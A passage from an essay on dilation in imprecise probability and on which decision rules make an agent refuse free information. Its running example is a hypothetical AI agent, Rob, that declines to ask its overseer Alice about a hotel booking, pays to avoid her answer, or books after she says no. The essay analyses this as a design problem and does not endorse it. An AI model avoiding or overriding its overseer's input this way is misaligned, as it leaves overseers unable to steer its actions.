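Isaac Levi and Teddy Seidenfeld noticed the phenomenon soon after Good published his theorem, and told him it was a problem for his argument. Good replied in a 1974 note, *A Little Learning Can Be Dangerous*. Seidenfeld and the statistician Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study in 1993. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) reviewed and extended the results.

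Their opening example has two coin flips. Each flip is known to be fair, but nothing is known about how the two are connected. The second coin might always match the first, always differ from it, or be independent of it. Before either flip, the probability of heads on the second is exactly one half. After the first flip, however it lands, that probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Pedersen and Wheeler's *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions* (2015) works through a case that Seidenfeld devised, which has nearly the same structure as Rob's. G is an event about which you know very little, with a probability between 0.1 and 0.9, and a fair coin is tossed independently of it. E is the event that either G happens and the coin lands heads, or G doesn't happen and the coin lands tails. The probability of E is exactly one half, because the coin is fair. But once you see heads, E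 happens exactly when G does, so its probability now ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. Seeing tails has the same effect.

They then add a bet. You can take a gamble that wins $1 if E happens and loses $1 if it does not, or pay 50 cents to avoid it. Before you see the coin, the gamble has an expected value of 0, so you take it. Afterwards its lowest expected value is −$0.80, so a Gamma-maximin chooser pays the 50 cents. Someone who foresees this would rather not look at the coin. In Rob's case, "her reply is right" corresponds to the mysterious event, and Rob learns from a yes only that her taste and the accuracy of her reply match.

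Both examples depend on not knowing which way the evidence points. Wasserman and Seidenfeld proved that a finding can dilate an event only if the credal set touches the "surface of independence", the set of probability functions on which the two are unrelated. Pedersen and Wheeler give a necessary and sufficient condition. Every possible finding must lower the event's probability for the members of the credal set that end up with the lowest probabilities, and raise it for those that end up with the highest. For Rob, dilation occurs exactly when the range for q has 0.5 in its interior, because a yes counts against the hotel for members below 0.5 and in its favour for members above 0.5.

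An agent with imprecise beliefs can't easily avoid such cases. Suppose it has one imprecise probability and can also consider tosses of a fair coin and a suitably biased one. Wasserman and Seidenfeld show that the fair coin then always dilates some event. One common way to build a credal set is to start from a single probability distribution and let a small share ε of the probability go anywhere. If the starting distribution is a smooth one on the real line, this produces dilation however small ε is. Some sets are immune, at least without the extra coins, and Wasserman and Seidenfeld conclude that immunity depends on a set's shape rather than its size. Around a uniform distribution, the immune sets are those that contain every distribution whose highest density is at most some fixed multiple of its lowest.

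None of this shows how often dilation affects an event that anyone cares about. Wasserman and Seidenfeld say they have no measure of that, though they point to real examples. Kurt Weichselberger and Sigrid Pöhlmann came across dilation while working on expert systems, the rule-based AI programs of the time, and suggested not gathering the information that causes it. That may be a reasonable engineering choice for an expert system, but when the information is an overseer's answer, it amounts to designing the agent not to ask.

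### Is dilation a defect?

Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation* (2014), describe two camps of philosophers who dislike dilation but disagree about what to blame for it. The first camp thinks dilation refutes imprecise probabilities. They argue that new evidence should reduce your ignorance or, if it is irrelevant, leave it unchanged, so a theory must be wrong if it lets an experiment increase your ignorance whatever the result. Pedersen and Wheeler place Roger White in this camp. According to them, he would use exact probabilities and, where evidence is lacking, rely on Laplace's principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that you have no reason to distinguish. For Rob, that would mean setting q at 0.5 and ignoring Alice.

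The other camp keeps imprecise probabilities but gives up the idea that one should always update on everything. Under Henry Kyburg's theory, for instance, one always uses the most precise estimate available, so a precise belief never widens in this way, and Rob would keep its 0.6. But this conflicts with Bayesian conditioning.

Pedersen and Wheeler reply that the most striking examples in this literature are badly described. These come from White and from James Joyce, whom they count among the advocates of imprecise probabilities. The examples typically present two events as independent, and then one mysteriously dilates the other. But "independent" can mean several things when beliefs are imprecise. Two events are stochastically independent if, for every member of the credal set, the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. One event is epistemically irrelevant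 to another if learning it leaves the estimate of the other unchanged. The two notions coincide for exact probabilities but can differ for a credal set. Stochastically independent events cannot dilate each other, so if dilation occurs, the events must be dependent under at least one member of the credal set.

This leads them to distinguish proper from improper dilation. Dilation is proper if the credal set correctly represents what you know about how the events are related, and improper if the set leaves out something you know. By this standard, Rob's dilation is proper only if Rob has no idea whether Alice's replies follow her taste or run against it. Most overseers are surely right more often than wrong, and an agent that knows this but still has a range of 0.1 to 0.9 is badly specified. This diagnosis helps a designer, but it solves only part of the problem, because Rob still refused to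 ask when the range was 0.55 to 0.9. To fix that, the designer would need evidence that Alice is more reliable than Rob is confident, which is much harder to get than evidence that she is right more than half the time.

A second defence is that the extra uncertainty was there all along. Constantinos Goutis, in a published comment on Wasserman and Seidenfeld, compares a precise starting probability to a projection. You know little about how the two events are related, but you don't notice while you look at only one of them. Rob's 0.6 is precise because it doesn't cover Alice's replies. To interpret a reply, Rob has to use the part of its opinion that was vague from the beginning.

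This seems right about the belief, since it is hard to see what evidence would justify an exact figure after you hear yes from someone whose yes may well mean no. But it doesn't follow that 0.6 was a good number to act on beforehand, and Wasserman and Seidenfeld disagree about this. According to one principle, an option that would be clearly unacceptable after every possible finding is unacceptable now. Rob violates this principle because he is happy to book today but would refuse after a yes and also after a no. Wasserman and Seidenfeld prove that any case of dilation violates the principle for some gamble. They write in their joint paper that such violations are unacceptable to many people, "including one of us", whom they identify as Wasserman. Seidenfeld elsewhere accepts dilation and rejects Gamma-maximin instead, since other decision rules can use the same spread-out belief without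 requiring anyone to turn down free information.

They also borrow a distinction from Levi. A set of probabilities may be a rough draft of an exact opinion that nobody has worked out yet, in which case more work will remove the dilation. Or the set may be a complete description of what the evidence supports, in which case there is no more exact opinion to work out. Rob's range for Alice's reliability looks more like the first kind, since a designer could ask her questions whose answers are already known and count how many she gets right. Her preferences on large and unfamiliar matters are harder to test this way, because there may be no known answers to check her against.

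In their 2015 paper, Pedersen and Wheeler go further and doubt that refusing free information is always a mistake. They call the rule against refusing it Good's Principle, and argue that its proofs assume too much for it to be an obvious general principle of rationality. Even agents with exact probabilities can violate it if they reject countable additivity, the axiom that lets one add up the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities. Such an agent can give an event a probability of one half, but a probability of zero conditional on each of infinitely many findings, one of which must occur. It would bet on the event now but refuse the bet whatever it learned. That can't happen to Rob, because Alice has only two possible answers.

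They also point out that Good's Principle and dilation both concern opinions held at a single time. They follow Levi in treating a conditional probability as a judgment you make now, on the supposition that something is true, rather than a forecast of what you will believe. (They cite an appendix of *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, a 2008 article by Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld, for a summary of Levi's position.) So dilation alone gives Rob no reason to avoid Alice. Rob has such a reason only if it also expects to adopt the spread-out belief when she answers and to choose by the worst case at that point.

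### Do people avoid information that dilates their beliefs?

Gamma-maximin and full Bayesian updating predict that people who dislike ambiguity will avoid such information in the laboratory. Several groups of economists have tested this, with mixed results.

*Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2019) reports the experiment closest to Rob's situation, which tested 91 Princeton undergraduates. Each student could bet $20 on the colour of a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each of two colours. A computer then told the student which colour had come up, but the message was true if a chip drawn from a bag was one colour and false if it was the other. The students didn't know how many chips of each colour the bag held. This is Rob's problem with a starting probability of one half. A Gamma-maximin chooser should value the bet less after either message and be willing to pay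 not to see the message.

To find out who disliked ambiguity, Shishkin and Ortoleva compared what each student would accept in place of this bet with what they would accept in place of a bet on an urn of unknown composition. After two students were dropped for nonsensical answers, 35 were classed as ambiguity-averse, 37 as neutral and 17 as ambiguity-seeking. Of the 35 averse students, 57% valued the bet the same after the message as before. Only 31% lowered their value, and the rest raised it. Students who disliked ambiguity more did not react more strongly to the message, once two outliers were excluded.

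The students could also give up part of the prize to get or avoid the message. Among the ambiguity-averse, 37% gave it a negative value, but so did 43% of the neutral students, who should be indifferent according to the theory. Ambiguity aversion therefore doesn't seem to be why people disliked the message. The ambiguity-seeking students came closer to the prediction, with 59% of them valuing the bet more highly after the message, but there were only 17 of them.

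In *A Test of Information Aversion*, Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020) got a very different result at Heidelberg with information that was always true. Their urn held 21 balls. Five were green and marked 1, and five were blue and marked 2. The other eleven were either green and marked 3 or blue and marked 4, in unknown proportions. One of the bets paid €10 if the ball was marked 3 or 4, and €4 otherwise. The chance of winning it is 11 in 21, however the eleven balls divide. But if you learn that the ball is green, the chance is anywhere from 0 to 11 in 16, because you don't know how many of the eleven are green. Learning that it is blue gives the same range, so learning the colour dilates the probability of winning.

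The 115 participants first chose a bet without knowing the colour of the ball. They then chose a bet on an identical urn after seeing the ball's colour, with every payoff €0.50 higher. Finally, they picked which of the two bets to keep. A Bayesian who starts out treating the two colours alike would take the extra money, but 61.7% kept the bet they had made without the information and gave up the €0.50. A Gamma-maximin chooser who thinks that between four and seven of the eleven balls are green would need a bonus of at least €0.48 to accept the bet with the information, which is close to the amount offered.

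Among participants who had shown ambiguity aversion in separate choices, 76.9% turned the information down, while the paper's figures imply that about 54% of the others did. The difference was statistically significant, and it is the best evidence that dilation can make people avoid information. But ambiguity aversion can't explain why more than half of the people who didn't display it gave up money to stay uninformed, so something else must account for a large part of the overall refusal rate.

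The published version of the study, Pasichnichenko and Kops's *Testing Negative Value of Information and Ambiguity Aversion*, helps to reconcile the two experiments. It reports that information has a negative value when it makes hedging against ambiguity impossible, and that information of ambiguous reliability does not reproduce this result. In the Heidelberg urn, a bet on "3 or 4" is a hedge because it wins on all eleven of the doubtful balls, and learning the colour removes the hedge. Rob's uninformed booking is a hedge in the same sense, since it is worth 2 however reliable Alice is. People seem to treat the two cases differently, although full Bayesian updating treats them alike.

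A third experiment also failed to find dilation directly. Wada and Kato (2024), in *An Experiment for Dilation Property in Ambiguity*, asked 66 students at Keiai University in Japan to price bets on an urn of unknown composition, and then to price them again supposing that someone had drawn a ball of a given colour and put it back. The 17 students who were ambiguity-averse should have lowered their prices whichever colour they imagined. But across the whole group, those who marked the ambiguous urn down most at first tended to raise their prices afterwards. Part of that may be an artefact, because any error in the first price for the ambiguous urn would shift the initial markdown and the later rise in the same direction. More than half of the students also gave different prices depending on the imagined colour, which suggests that they took the first ball as a clue to the urn's contents.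 In a follow-up with real draws, Wada and Kato again found no drop in prices, though more students said that they felt confused after a second draw than after the first.

The evidence that people pay to avoid dilating information comes from a case where the information was true. When people didn't know whether a message was true or false, most of those who dislike ambiguity acted as they had before receiving it. Shishkin and Ortoleva suggest that they may be using a different updating rule, or deciding in advance not to process a message that could only make them worse off. Rob, as described so far, can do neither, because it conditions every member of its credal set on whatever Alice says. It can disregard her answer only by not asking for it.

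## Which decision rules forbid, permit or require refusing information

Rob refuses to hear from Alice because it combines an imprecise opinion of her reliability, full Bayesian updating, and a decision rule based only on the worst case. We can change the rule while keeping the beliefs and the updating the same. Rob still puts the probability that Alice likes the hotel at 0.6, so booking is worth 2, and still assumes only that her reliability q is between 0.1 and 0.9.

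Rob also needs a way to account for its later choices. Suppose it uses sophisticated choice, which means predicting what it will do after the reply and using that prediction to decide now. Bradley and Steele compare this to Odysseus, who would most like to stay on board untied and hear the Sirens, but knows he would jump and so has himself tied to the mast. On this approach, an answer is worth as much as the choices it leads to. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces this way of valuing evidence to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson, who proved Good's result decades before Good did.

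### Gamma-maximin breaks up a hedge

Rob can respond to Alice's reply in four ways, and their expected values depend on how reliable she is.

| Policy | q = 0.1 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book whatever she says | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Book only if she says yes | −3 | 1 | 5 |
| Book only if she says no | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| Never book | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under Gamma-maximin, the best policy is to book whatever she says, which has a worst case of 2. But after either reply, booking has a worst case of −7.1, so Rob can't count on itself to follow that policy. Asking therefore leads to the last row of the table and not asking leads to the first, so Gamma-maximin requires Rob to refuse the answer.

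This violates the sure-thing principle, since Rob prefers doing nothing after a yes and also after a no, yet prefers booking now.

The table shows why. Booking only on a yes goes badly if Alice is unreliable, and booking only on a no goes badly if she is reliable. Each policy has a worst case of −3, so Rob would reject either one by itself. Booking regardless of her answer combines the two bets, and the uncertainty about q cancels out. Once Alice has replied, only one of the bets remains, so Rob no longer wants to book.

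An optimistic rule can lead an agent to refuse information too. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, also discusses Gamma-maximax, which selects the option whose *highest* expected utility is highest. Suppose Rob uses this rule and puts the probability that Alice likes the hotel at 0.4, so booking is worth −2 and it would rather do nothing. After either reply, the top of its probability range is about 0.86, and booking looks worth as much as 7.1. Rob foresees that it would book whatever she said, so it would give up as much as 2 units of utility to avoid asking. The pessimistic and optimistic rules both judge an option by one end of its range of expected utilities, and the committee member who sets that end can change when the answer comes in.

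### Rules that leave the choice open

Under E-admissibility, Rob's later choice is less predictable, because the rule permits both booking and doing nothing after either reply. If Alice says yes, booking has higher expected utility than doing nothing according to the members of his credal set that put her reliability above 0.4, and lower according to those that put it below 0.4. If she says no, booking has higher expected utility according to the members below 0.6, and lower according to those above.

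Maximality gives the same result, because the two rules are equivalent when there are only two options. They differed earlier on booking half the stay, which maximality permitted and E-admissibility ruled out. That difference disappears if Rob may toss a fair coin to choose between booking and doing nothing. The toss is worth 5 on average if Alice likes the hotel and −5 if she doesn't, against 4.5 and −5.5 for the half stay, so it is better whatever the probability that she likes the hotel. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues show in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* (2003) that the two rules can still differ when such mixtures are available, if the credal set lacks its boundary points.

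E-admissibility can permit two options without Rob being indifferent between them. Rob has no ranking of booking and doing nothing, because the members disagree by more than 15 units about the value of booking after either reply. A bonus of 0.1 for doing nothing therefore leaves both options permitted, whereas it would settle the choice if Rob were indifferent.

Seidenfeld's *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988) is about this contrast. Ordering requires that an agent can compare any two options and that its preferences are transitive. Independence requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a gamble between A and C to the same gamble with B in place of A. It is the sure-thing principle's counterpart for gambles with known probabilities. A decision theory that permits choices like those in Ellsberg's urn problem has to give up either ordering or independence.

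Gamma-maximin keeps ordering because it gives every option a single score, its worst case. But it violates the sure-thing principle, as two pairs of rows in the table show. "Never book" beats "book only on a yes" by 0 to −3. These policies differ only in what Rob does after a yes, and both do nothing after a no. If both are changed so that Rob books after a no, they become "book only on a no" and "book whatever she says", and the second now wins by 2 to −3. Under the sure-thing principle, making the same change to both policies should not affect which one is preferred.

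E-admissibility gives up ordering instead. For each member, booking after a yes adds 10q − 4, whatever Rob does after a no. No member's preference reverses, and the committee is split in the same way both times. Rob prefers to book now but has no preference after either reply, which seems to violate the version of the sure-thing principle that Ellsberg used. But that version relies on the assumption that anyone who doesn't prefer booking finds doing nothing at least as good, which doesn't follow without ordering.

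### Why a unanimous committee may still not ask

Rob's committee as a whole might not welcome Alice's answer, even though no member would pay to avoid it if deciding alone.

Bradley and Steele explain how an agent with imprecise beliefs can end up refusing information. Each probability in the agent's set favors asking, provided the agent will then act on that probability. But the best response to the reply under 0.9 is the opposite of the best response under 0.1, and the agent is not guaranteed to follow either. Under Gamma-maximin, the agent is certain to do nothing after asking, so not asking has the higher expected value under both probabilities.

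Under maximality, the members can't tell what the committee will do. Bradley and Steele suggest that each member should then give asking a separate value for every way the later choices might go. For the member at 0.9, these values are −3, 0, 2 and 5, while not asking is worth exactly 2. In their version of maximality, one option rules out another only if every member's lowest value for the first is above that member's highest value for the second. The 0.9 member's values for asking fall on both sides of 2, so neither option rules out the other, and Rob may ask or refuse.

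They then prove the general result that maximality always permits an agent to take free evidence. Whatever the agent finds, the options permitted afterwards include the best one according to each probability function in its set. The set of values that a function assigns to learning therefore includes the value of learning and then choosing the best option according to that function. By Good's theorem, this is at least as high as the value of not learning, so not learning can never rule out learning. The proof carries over to E-admissibility.

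Bradley and Steele resolve their trilemma by giving up the claim that paying to avoid free evidence is always irrational. They replace it with the weaker claim that doing so should never be the only permitted choice. Maximality and E-admissibility satisfy this weaker claim, but Gamma-maximin does not. Bradley and Steele think no plausible rule for imprecise beliefs can do better, and they regard giving up imprecise beliefs as a last resort.

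By Bradley and Steele's method, the weaker test of maximality permits Rob to pay as much as 5 to avoid Alice's free answer, whereas under Gamma-maximin it would never pay more than 2. If Rob asks, the committee might book only on a no. The member at 0.9 values that at −3, the same as paying 5 to book without asking. Bradley and Steele say that a sensible person would ignore unhelpful evidence instead of paying to stay ignorant of it, but their rule doesn't require this of Rob.

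### Is permission enough?

A designer who needs Rob to ask can't rely on a rule that merely permits asking, because Rob could always refuse without breaking it. The designer could add an instruction to ask whenever asking is permitted. Maximality and E-admissibility always permit gathering free evidence, so this instruction would never conflict with them.

But Rob also has to act after the reply, and a real system will have some way of choosing what to do. If Rob can predict the choice, the members no longer face several open possibilities, and Bradley and Steele's theorem may not apply. The next table shows the result for several ways of choosing.

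| How Rob chooses after the reply | Value of asking | Is asking permitted? |
|---|---|---|
| It can't predict | a set of values for each member | yes, and so is refusing |
| It does what Alice says | −3 to 5, depending on q | yes, and so is refusing |
| It books whatever she says | 2 | yes, but paying to avoid it is not |
| It tosses a fair coin | 1 | no |
| It takes the option with the better worst case | 0 | no |

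As the last two rows show, whether E-admissibility permits asking depends on how the agent breaks ties, which the rule leaves unspecified. If the agent breaks ties by the worst case, it must refuse to ask, as it must under Gamma-maximin, because under every member asking leads to doing nothing. Breaking ties with a coin toss also rules out asking, because under every member a booking made that way has an expected value of 1, which is less than the 2 that Rob gets by not asking.

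Having Rob do what Alice says avoids this problem and is probably what an overseer would want. E-admissibility still only permits Rob to ask, so the designer also needs the extra instruction. Even then, Rob can't always obey. After a no, E-admissibility permits Rob to do nothing only if at least one member assigns Alice a reliability, q, at least as high as Rob's confidence that she likes the hotel. If that confidence were 90% and Rob's range for q stopped at 0.8, every member would still assign a probability of at least 0.69 to her liking the hotel after a no. Rob would then have to book it even though she said no, whatever tie-breaking rule its designer gave it.

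### Refusing information with exact probabilities

Agents with exact probabilities can also violate the sure-thing principle, and they can refuse information for the same reason. The standard example comes from Maurice Allais. In the version in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow 2019), you hold one of 100 lottery tickets and choose between a sure $1,000 and a gamble. The gamble pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,000 on tickets 2 to 11, and $1,000 on the rest. Many people take the sure $1,000. But if tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many of the same people take the gamble, even though both options changed in the same way.

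The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory that allows such preferences. An expected-utility maximiser can value an option by starting from its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. In Buchak's theory, a function r first adjusts the probability. If r(x) = x², improvements count for less than their probability, so bad outcomes count for more. For an option with three possible outcomes, from worst to best, the value is

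worst + r(Pr(at least middle)) × (middle − worst) + r(Pr(best)) × (best − middle)

If the payoffs in dollars are also the utilities, the sure thing is worth 1,000 and the gamble about 990. Suppose you can first learn whether your ticket is one of the first eleven. If it is, the gamble is worth about 1,653, so you will switch to it. If it isn't, both options pay $1,000. Finding out therefore amounts to taking the gamble, and you would pay nearly $10 to avoid finding out.

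We can apply this to Rob, with a probability of exactly 0.9 that Alice likes the hotel and a reliability of exactly 0.8. Booking at once is worth

−10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2

If Rob asks and Alice says yes, it books. If she says no, the probability that she likes the hotel falls to 0.69, and booking is worth −10 + 0.69² × 20, or about −0.4, so Rob does nothing. Asking thus leads to a gain of 10 with probability 0.72, a loss of 10 with probability 0.02, and otherwise 0. Its value is

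−10 + 0.98² × 10 + 0.72² × 10 = 4.79

Rob would give up as much as 1.41 to avoid asking. Although Rob is wary of losses and asking cuts the chance of one from 10% to 2%, it also cuts the chance of the best outcome from 90% to 72%, which matters more by Rob's weights. According to Campbell-Moore and Salow, Buchak's explanation is that evidence can be misleading, meaning that it can lead you to a worse action than you would have taken without it. For an expected-utility maximiser, the chance of being led to a better action always makes up for this risk, but for someone who weighs bad outcomes more heavily it may not.

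An expected-utility maximiser with the same probabilities has no objection to asking Alice, but books even if she says no. The risk-averse Rob would not book if she said no, but prefers not to ask her. Rob refuses to ask only when her reliability is between about 0.79 and 0.89. Below that range, Rob would book even if she said no, so asking makes no difference. Above it, her answer is reliable enough to be worth having.

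Campbell-Moore and Salow show that an agent with the attitude to risk that Buchak describes can do better by avoiding evidence, even when the value of inquiry is measured by how accurate it makes the agent's beliefs. They argue against Buchak's suggestion that avoiding evidence might be a reasonable means to one's goals but still fail by the standards of good inquiry. So giving such an agent a separate interest in accurate beliefs would not guarantee that it asks its overseers for information.

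Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, proves that any violation of independence leads to some case where the agent refuses information. Suppose you prefer A to B, but prefer a gamble that gives B on heads and C on tails to one that gives A on heads and C on tails. Someone offers to show you how the coin landed before you choose. If you look and see heads, you will take A. Looking therefore gives you A on heads and C on tails, which you like less than the gamble you could have chosen without looking, so you decline to look. Wakker notes that the same argument works for the sure-thing principle.

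The theorem assumes that information leaves your desires unchanged and that you can't commit to a choice in advance. It also assumes that you can rank every pair of options, as Sobel (1989) observed in a commentary on Wakker's paper. An agent following E-admissibility can't rank every pair, so the theorem doesn't imply that it must refuse information. Wakker grants that his argument may look circular, since a critic can always reply that the information was not really free. He is happy for readers to treat it as a proposal about what a good theory of choice should satisfy.

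One could also argue, conversely, that if it is reasonable to value a guaranteed payoff, it may be reasonable to decline information that would lead you to give it up. That is a fair defence of someone whose own money is at stake, but it is less convincing for Rob, because the payoffs belong to Alice and she is the one offering the information.

Schlee (1991), in *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, found an exception for *perfect* information, which removes all the relevant uncertainty. An agent that violates independence never refuses such information if and only if it obeys a weak dominance condition: an option is at least as good as another overall if its outcome is at least as good in every possible case. Buchak's theory satisfies this condition. If Alice were never wrong, asking would be worth 8.1 to the risk-averse Rob, compared with 6.2 for booking.

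Violating the sure-thing principle can lead an agent to refuse information, but it does not itself make the agent want to ask. A moderately imprecise Gamma-maximin Rob would give up more for a truthful answer than a confident Bayesian would, but so would a Bayesian at the bottom of Rob's range, who obeys the principle and would give up just as much as Rob.

### Trusting a better-informed self

An agent might respect evidence in some sense even if it sometimes refuses to collect it. Molinari (2023), in *Trust the Evidence*, proposes that an agent values evidence if it treats its better-informed self as an expert. Molinari calls this deference, but it concerns whose opinions the agent trusts, not whether it lets Alice decide if the booking goes ahead.

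The simplest version of this idea would require Rob to adopt now the range of probabilities it expects its expert to have. Roger White used this requirement to argue against imprecise beliefs. Rob knows that its range will be 0.14 to 0.93 after either reply, so it would have to give up its exact probability of 0.6 before hearing the reply.

Molinari's alternative defines trust in terms of bets instead of ranges. An agent finds a bet desirable if every member of its credal set gives the bet a positive expected value. Under Strong Total Trust, the agent finds a bet desirable on the supposition that the expert does. Weak Total Trust requires only that, on the same supposition, the agent not want to take the other side of the bet. Molinari proves that imprecise agents always trust their updated selves in the strong sense, provided that every member of the credal set gives every possibility a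 nonzero probability. If every member gives a bet a positive expected value after each of several findings, every member also does so on the supposition that one of those findings is true.

An equivalent formulation uses a sealed box that contains booking, unless Rob's updated self would definitely prefer doing nothing, in which case it contains doing nothing. If there is any chance that his updated self would definitely prefer doing nothing, Rob strictly prefers the box to plain booking. If q ranges from 0.7 to 0.9, the box amounts to following Alice's answer, which is worth between 3 and 5.

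With the original range of 0.1 to 0.9, the updated committee is always split, so it never has a definite preference. The box then always contains booking, and Rob's trust in its later self has no effect. In this same case, Gamma-maximin requires Rob to pay not to ask. Molinari accepts that an agent can trust its informed self completely and still pay to avoid becoming it, so a designer can't rely on the principle to ensure that the agent will ask.

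The sealed box does suggest a useful tie-breaker, though. Rob could stay with the option it preferred before asking unless every member comes to prefer the other one. By Molinari's result, no member then expects to lose by asking, and E-admissibility and maximality both permit Rob to choose this way. This would remove the motive for not asking, but Rob often wouldn't act on what it heard. It would go on booking after a no from Alice whenever any member still favoured booking.

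Molinari's principles also allow an agent to trust an expert who isn't certain of being the best judge. A stricter principle, which Molinari calls Identity Reflection, requires the agent to adopt the expert's entire credal set once it learns what that set is, and rules out trusting such a modest expert. This could matter for human overseers, who have good reason to be modest about their own judgment.

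The results about sealed boxes hold only for choices between two options. Strong and Weak Total Trust depend on which bets the agent finds desirable, and two credal sets can make the same bets desirable even though E-admissibility permits different choices when there are three or more options. Molinari concedes that this notion of a desirable bet fits poorly with Gamma-maximin, though he thinks there are independent reasons to reject that rule.

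## How the agent revises its beliefs

Rob learns something about the hotel from Alice's reply, and also a little about her reliability, because a given answer is more likely at some levels of reliability than at others. Full Bayesian updating uses only part of this information, because it keeps every member of Rob's committee, however badly that member predicted the reply. Other updating rules drop the members that predicted badly. To see the effect of the updating rule, we can return to Gamma-maximin and sophisticated choice, with a probability of 0.6 that Alice likes the hotel and a reliability q anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and change only that rule.

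### Keeping only the best predictors

The best-known alternative is maximum-likelihood updating, which Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating*, traces to a 1993 paper by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. The agent keeps only the probability functions that gave the highest probability to what it has just learned, and conditions those in the usual way. If C is the credal set and E is the finding, the agent keeps

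{ p in C : p(E) ≥ p′(E) for every p′ in C }

For Rob, the probability that Alice says yes is 0.6q + 0.4(1 − q), or 0.4 + 0.2q, which is highest at q = 0.9. If she says yes, Rob therefore keeps only the member at 0.9, and his probability that she likes the hotel rises to 0.93. The probability that she says no is 0.6 − 0.2q, which is highest at q = 0.1, so if she says no, Rob keeps only the member at 0.1. Under that member, Alice usually says the opposite of what she means, so her no is evidence that she likes the hotel. Rob's probability again rises to 0.93, and he books the hotel whichever answer she gives.

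Asking Alice and then booking regardless of her answer is worth 2 under Rob's present beliefs, the same as booking without asking. So Rob no longer has a reason to avoid asking, but it has no reason to ask either, and even a tiny drawback to contacting Alice would stop it from asking. If it does ask and she says no, it books anyway.

This happens because Rob initially thinks that Alice probably likes the hotel, and each answer is most probable on the assumption that fits this belief. If Rob instead started with a probability of 0.4 that she likes it, it would treat both answers as evidence that she doesn't and end up at 0.07. If it started at 0.51, it would end up at about 0.90 after either answer. Yet in that case the answer had a probability of 0.508 on the best assumption and 0.492 on the worst, which is a very weak reason to discard every assumption but the best.

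Under maximum-likelihood updating, if Alice's reliability ranges from 0.55 to 0.9, a no leaves Rob's credence that it should book at 0.55, and it still books. If the range is 0.7 to 0.9, a no lowers that credence to 0.39, and Rob does nothing. Rob obeys a no only if the bottom of the range is above 0.6. Under full Bayesian updating, Rob won't even ask Alice if her reliability might be below that same threshold.

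Maximum-likelihood updating can also make an agent avoid asking. Suppose Rob can book a refundable room, worth 7 if Alice likes the hotel and −4 if she doesn't. At a probability of 0.6 that she likes it, the refundable room is worth 2.6 and the ordinary booking is worth 2, so Rob prefers the refundable room. After either answer from Alice, Rob's probability will be 0.93, and it will switch to the ordinary booking, which will then look better by 8.6 to 6.2. By Rob's current probability, that switch would lose 0.6, so Rob would give up as much as 0.6 to avoid hearing from her. Rob avoids her answer here because it would become too bold, rather than too cautious as it would under full Bayesian updating.

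An agent whose belief moves in the same direction whatever the answer can also accept bets that together guarantee a loss. Gong and Meng (2017) call this sure loss in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*. Before asking, Rob would pay 0.35 for a ticket that returns 1 if Alice dislikes the hotel, since it values the ticket at 0.4. After either answer, it would pay 0.90 for a ticket that returns 1 if she likes it. Rob would then have paid 1.25 for two tickets that together return exactly 1. Gong and Meng prove that full Bayesian updating never leads to sure loss.

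### Dempster's rule and the geometric rule

Statisticians and computer scientists use two other rules, which work directly with the highest and lowest probabilities in the credal set. Dempster's rule, named after the statistician Arthur Dempster, is central to a theory of evidence known as Dempster–Shafer theory. Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed the geometric rule in 1977 as an alternative. For an event A and a finding E, the rules are

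Dempster: highest p(A | E) = highest p(A and E) / highest p(E)

Geometric: lowest p(A | E) = lowest p(A and E) / lowest p(E)

To get the other end of the range, one applies the same formula to "not A" and subtracts the result from 1.

Augustin and Schollmeyer (2021), in *On Focusing, Soft and Strong Revision of Choquet Capacities*, explain how these formulas relate to dropping members of the committee. For one large class of credal sets, Dempster's rule amounts to keeping the members that gave the finding its highest probability, as in maximum-likelihood updating. The geometric rule amounts to keeping those that gave it the lowest. The class consists of Choquet capacities of order 2, for which the lowest probabilities of any two events A and B satisfy

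lowest p(A or B) + lowest p(A and B) ≥ lowest p(A) + lowest p(B)

Rob's credal set is not in this class. If A is "Alice likes the hotel" and B is "she says yes", the left side is 0.64 + 0.06 and the right side is 0.6 + 0.42. Dempster's formula and maximum-likelihood updating therefore give Rob different results.

| Updating rule | Belief after either answer | Rob then | Rob would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
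| Full Bayesian | 0.14 to 0.93 | does nothing | 2 to avoid asking |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.93 | books | nothing either way |
| Dempster's formula | 0.38 to 0.93 | does nothing | 2 to avoid asking |
| Geometric formula | 0.14 to 0.90 | does nothing | 2 to avoid asking |

Under all four rules, Rob does the same thing whether Alice says yes or no.

Gong and Meng use the puzzle of the three prisoners to show what can go wrong with such rules. One of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be chosen at random for parole, and the other two will be executed. A asks the guard to name one of the others who will die, and the guard truthfully names B. The guard had to name B if C will live, but could have named either B or C if A will live. A's chance of living is therefore δ/(1 + δ), where δ is the probability that the guard names B when A will live.

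Full Bayesian updating allows every value of δ, so A's chance goes from exactly 1/3 to anywhere between 0 and 1/2. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2, which amounts to assuming that δ is 1, and the geometric rule gives 0, which amounts to assuming that δ is 0. If the guard had named C, each rule would have required the matching assumption about C. Under Dempster's rule, A therefore assumes that the guard was bound to name B if he names B, and C if he names C. These assumptions can't both be true, and Gong and Meng call the reasoning a logical fallacy. Maximum-likelihood updating leads Rob to make the same mistake, treating Alice as 90% reliable if she says yes and 10% reliable if she says no.

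They also make a milder version of this complaint against full Bayesian updating, because the assumptions behind the top and bottom of its range swap depending on the answer. Its range is always at least as wide as those of the other two rules, and it is the most prone to dilation of the three.

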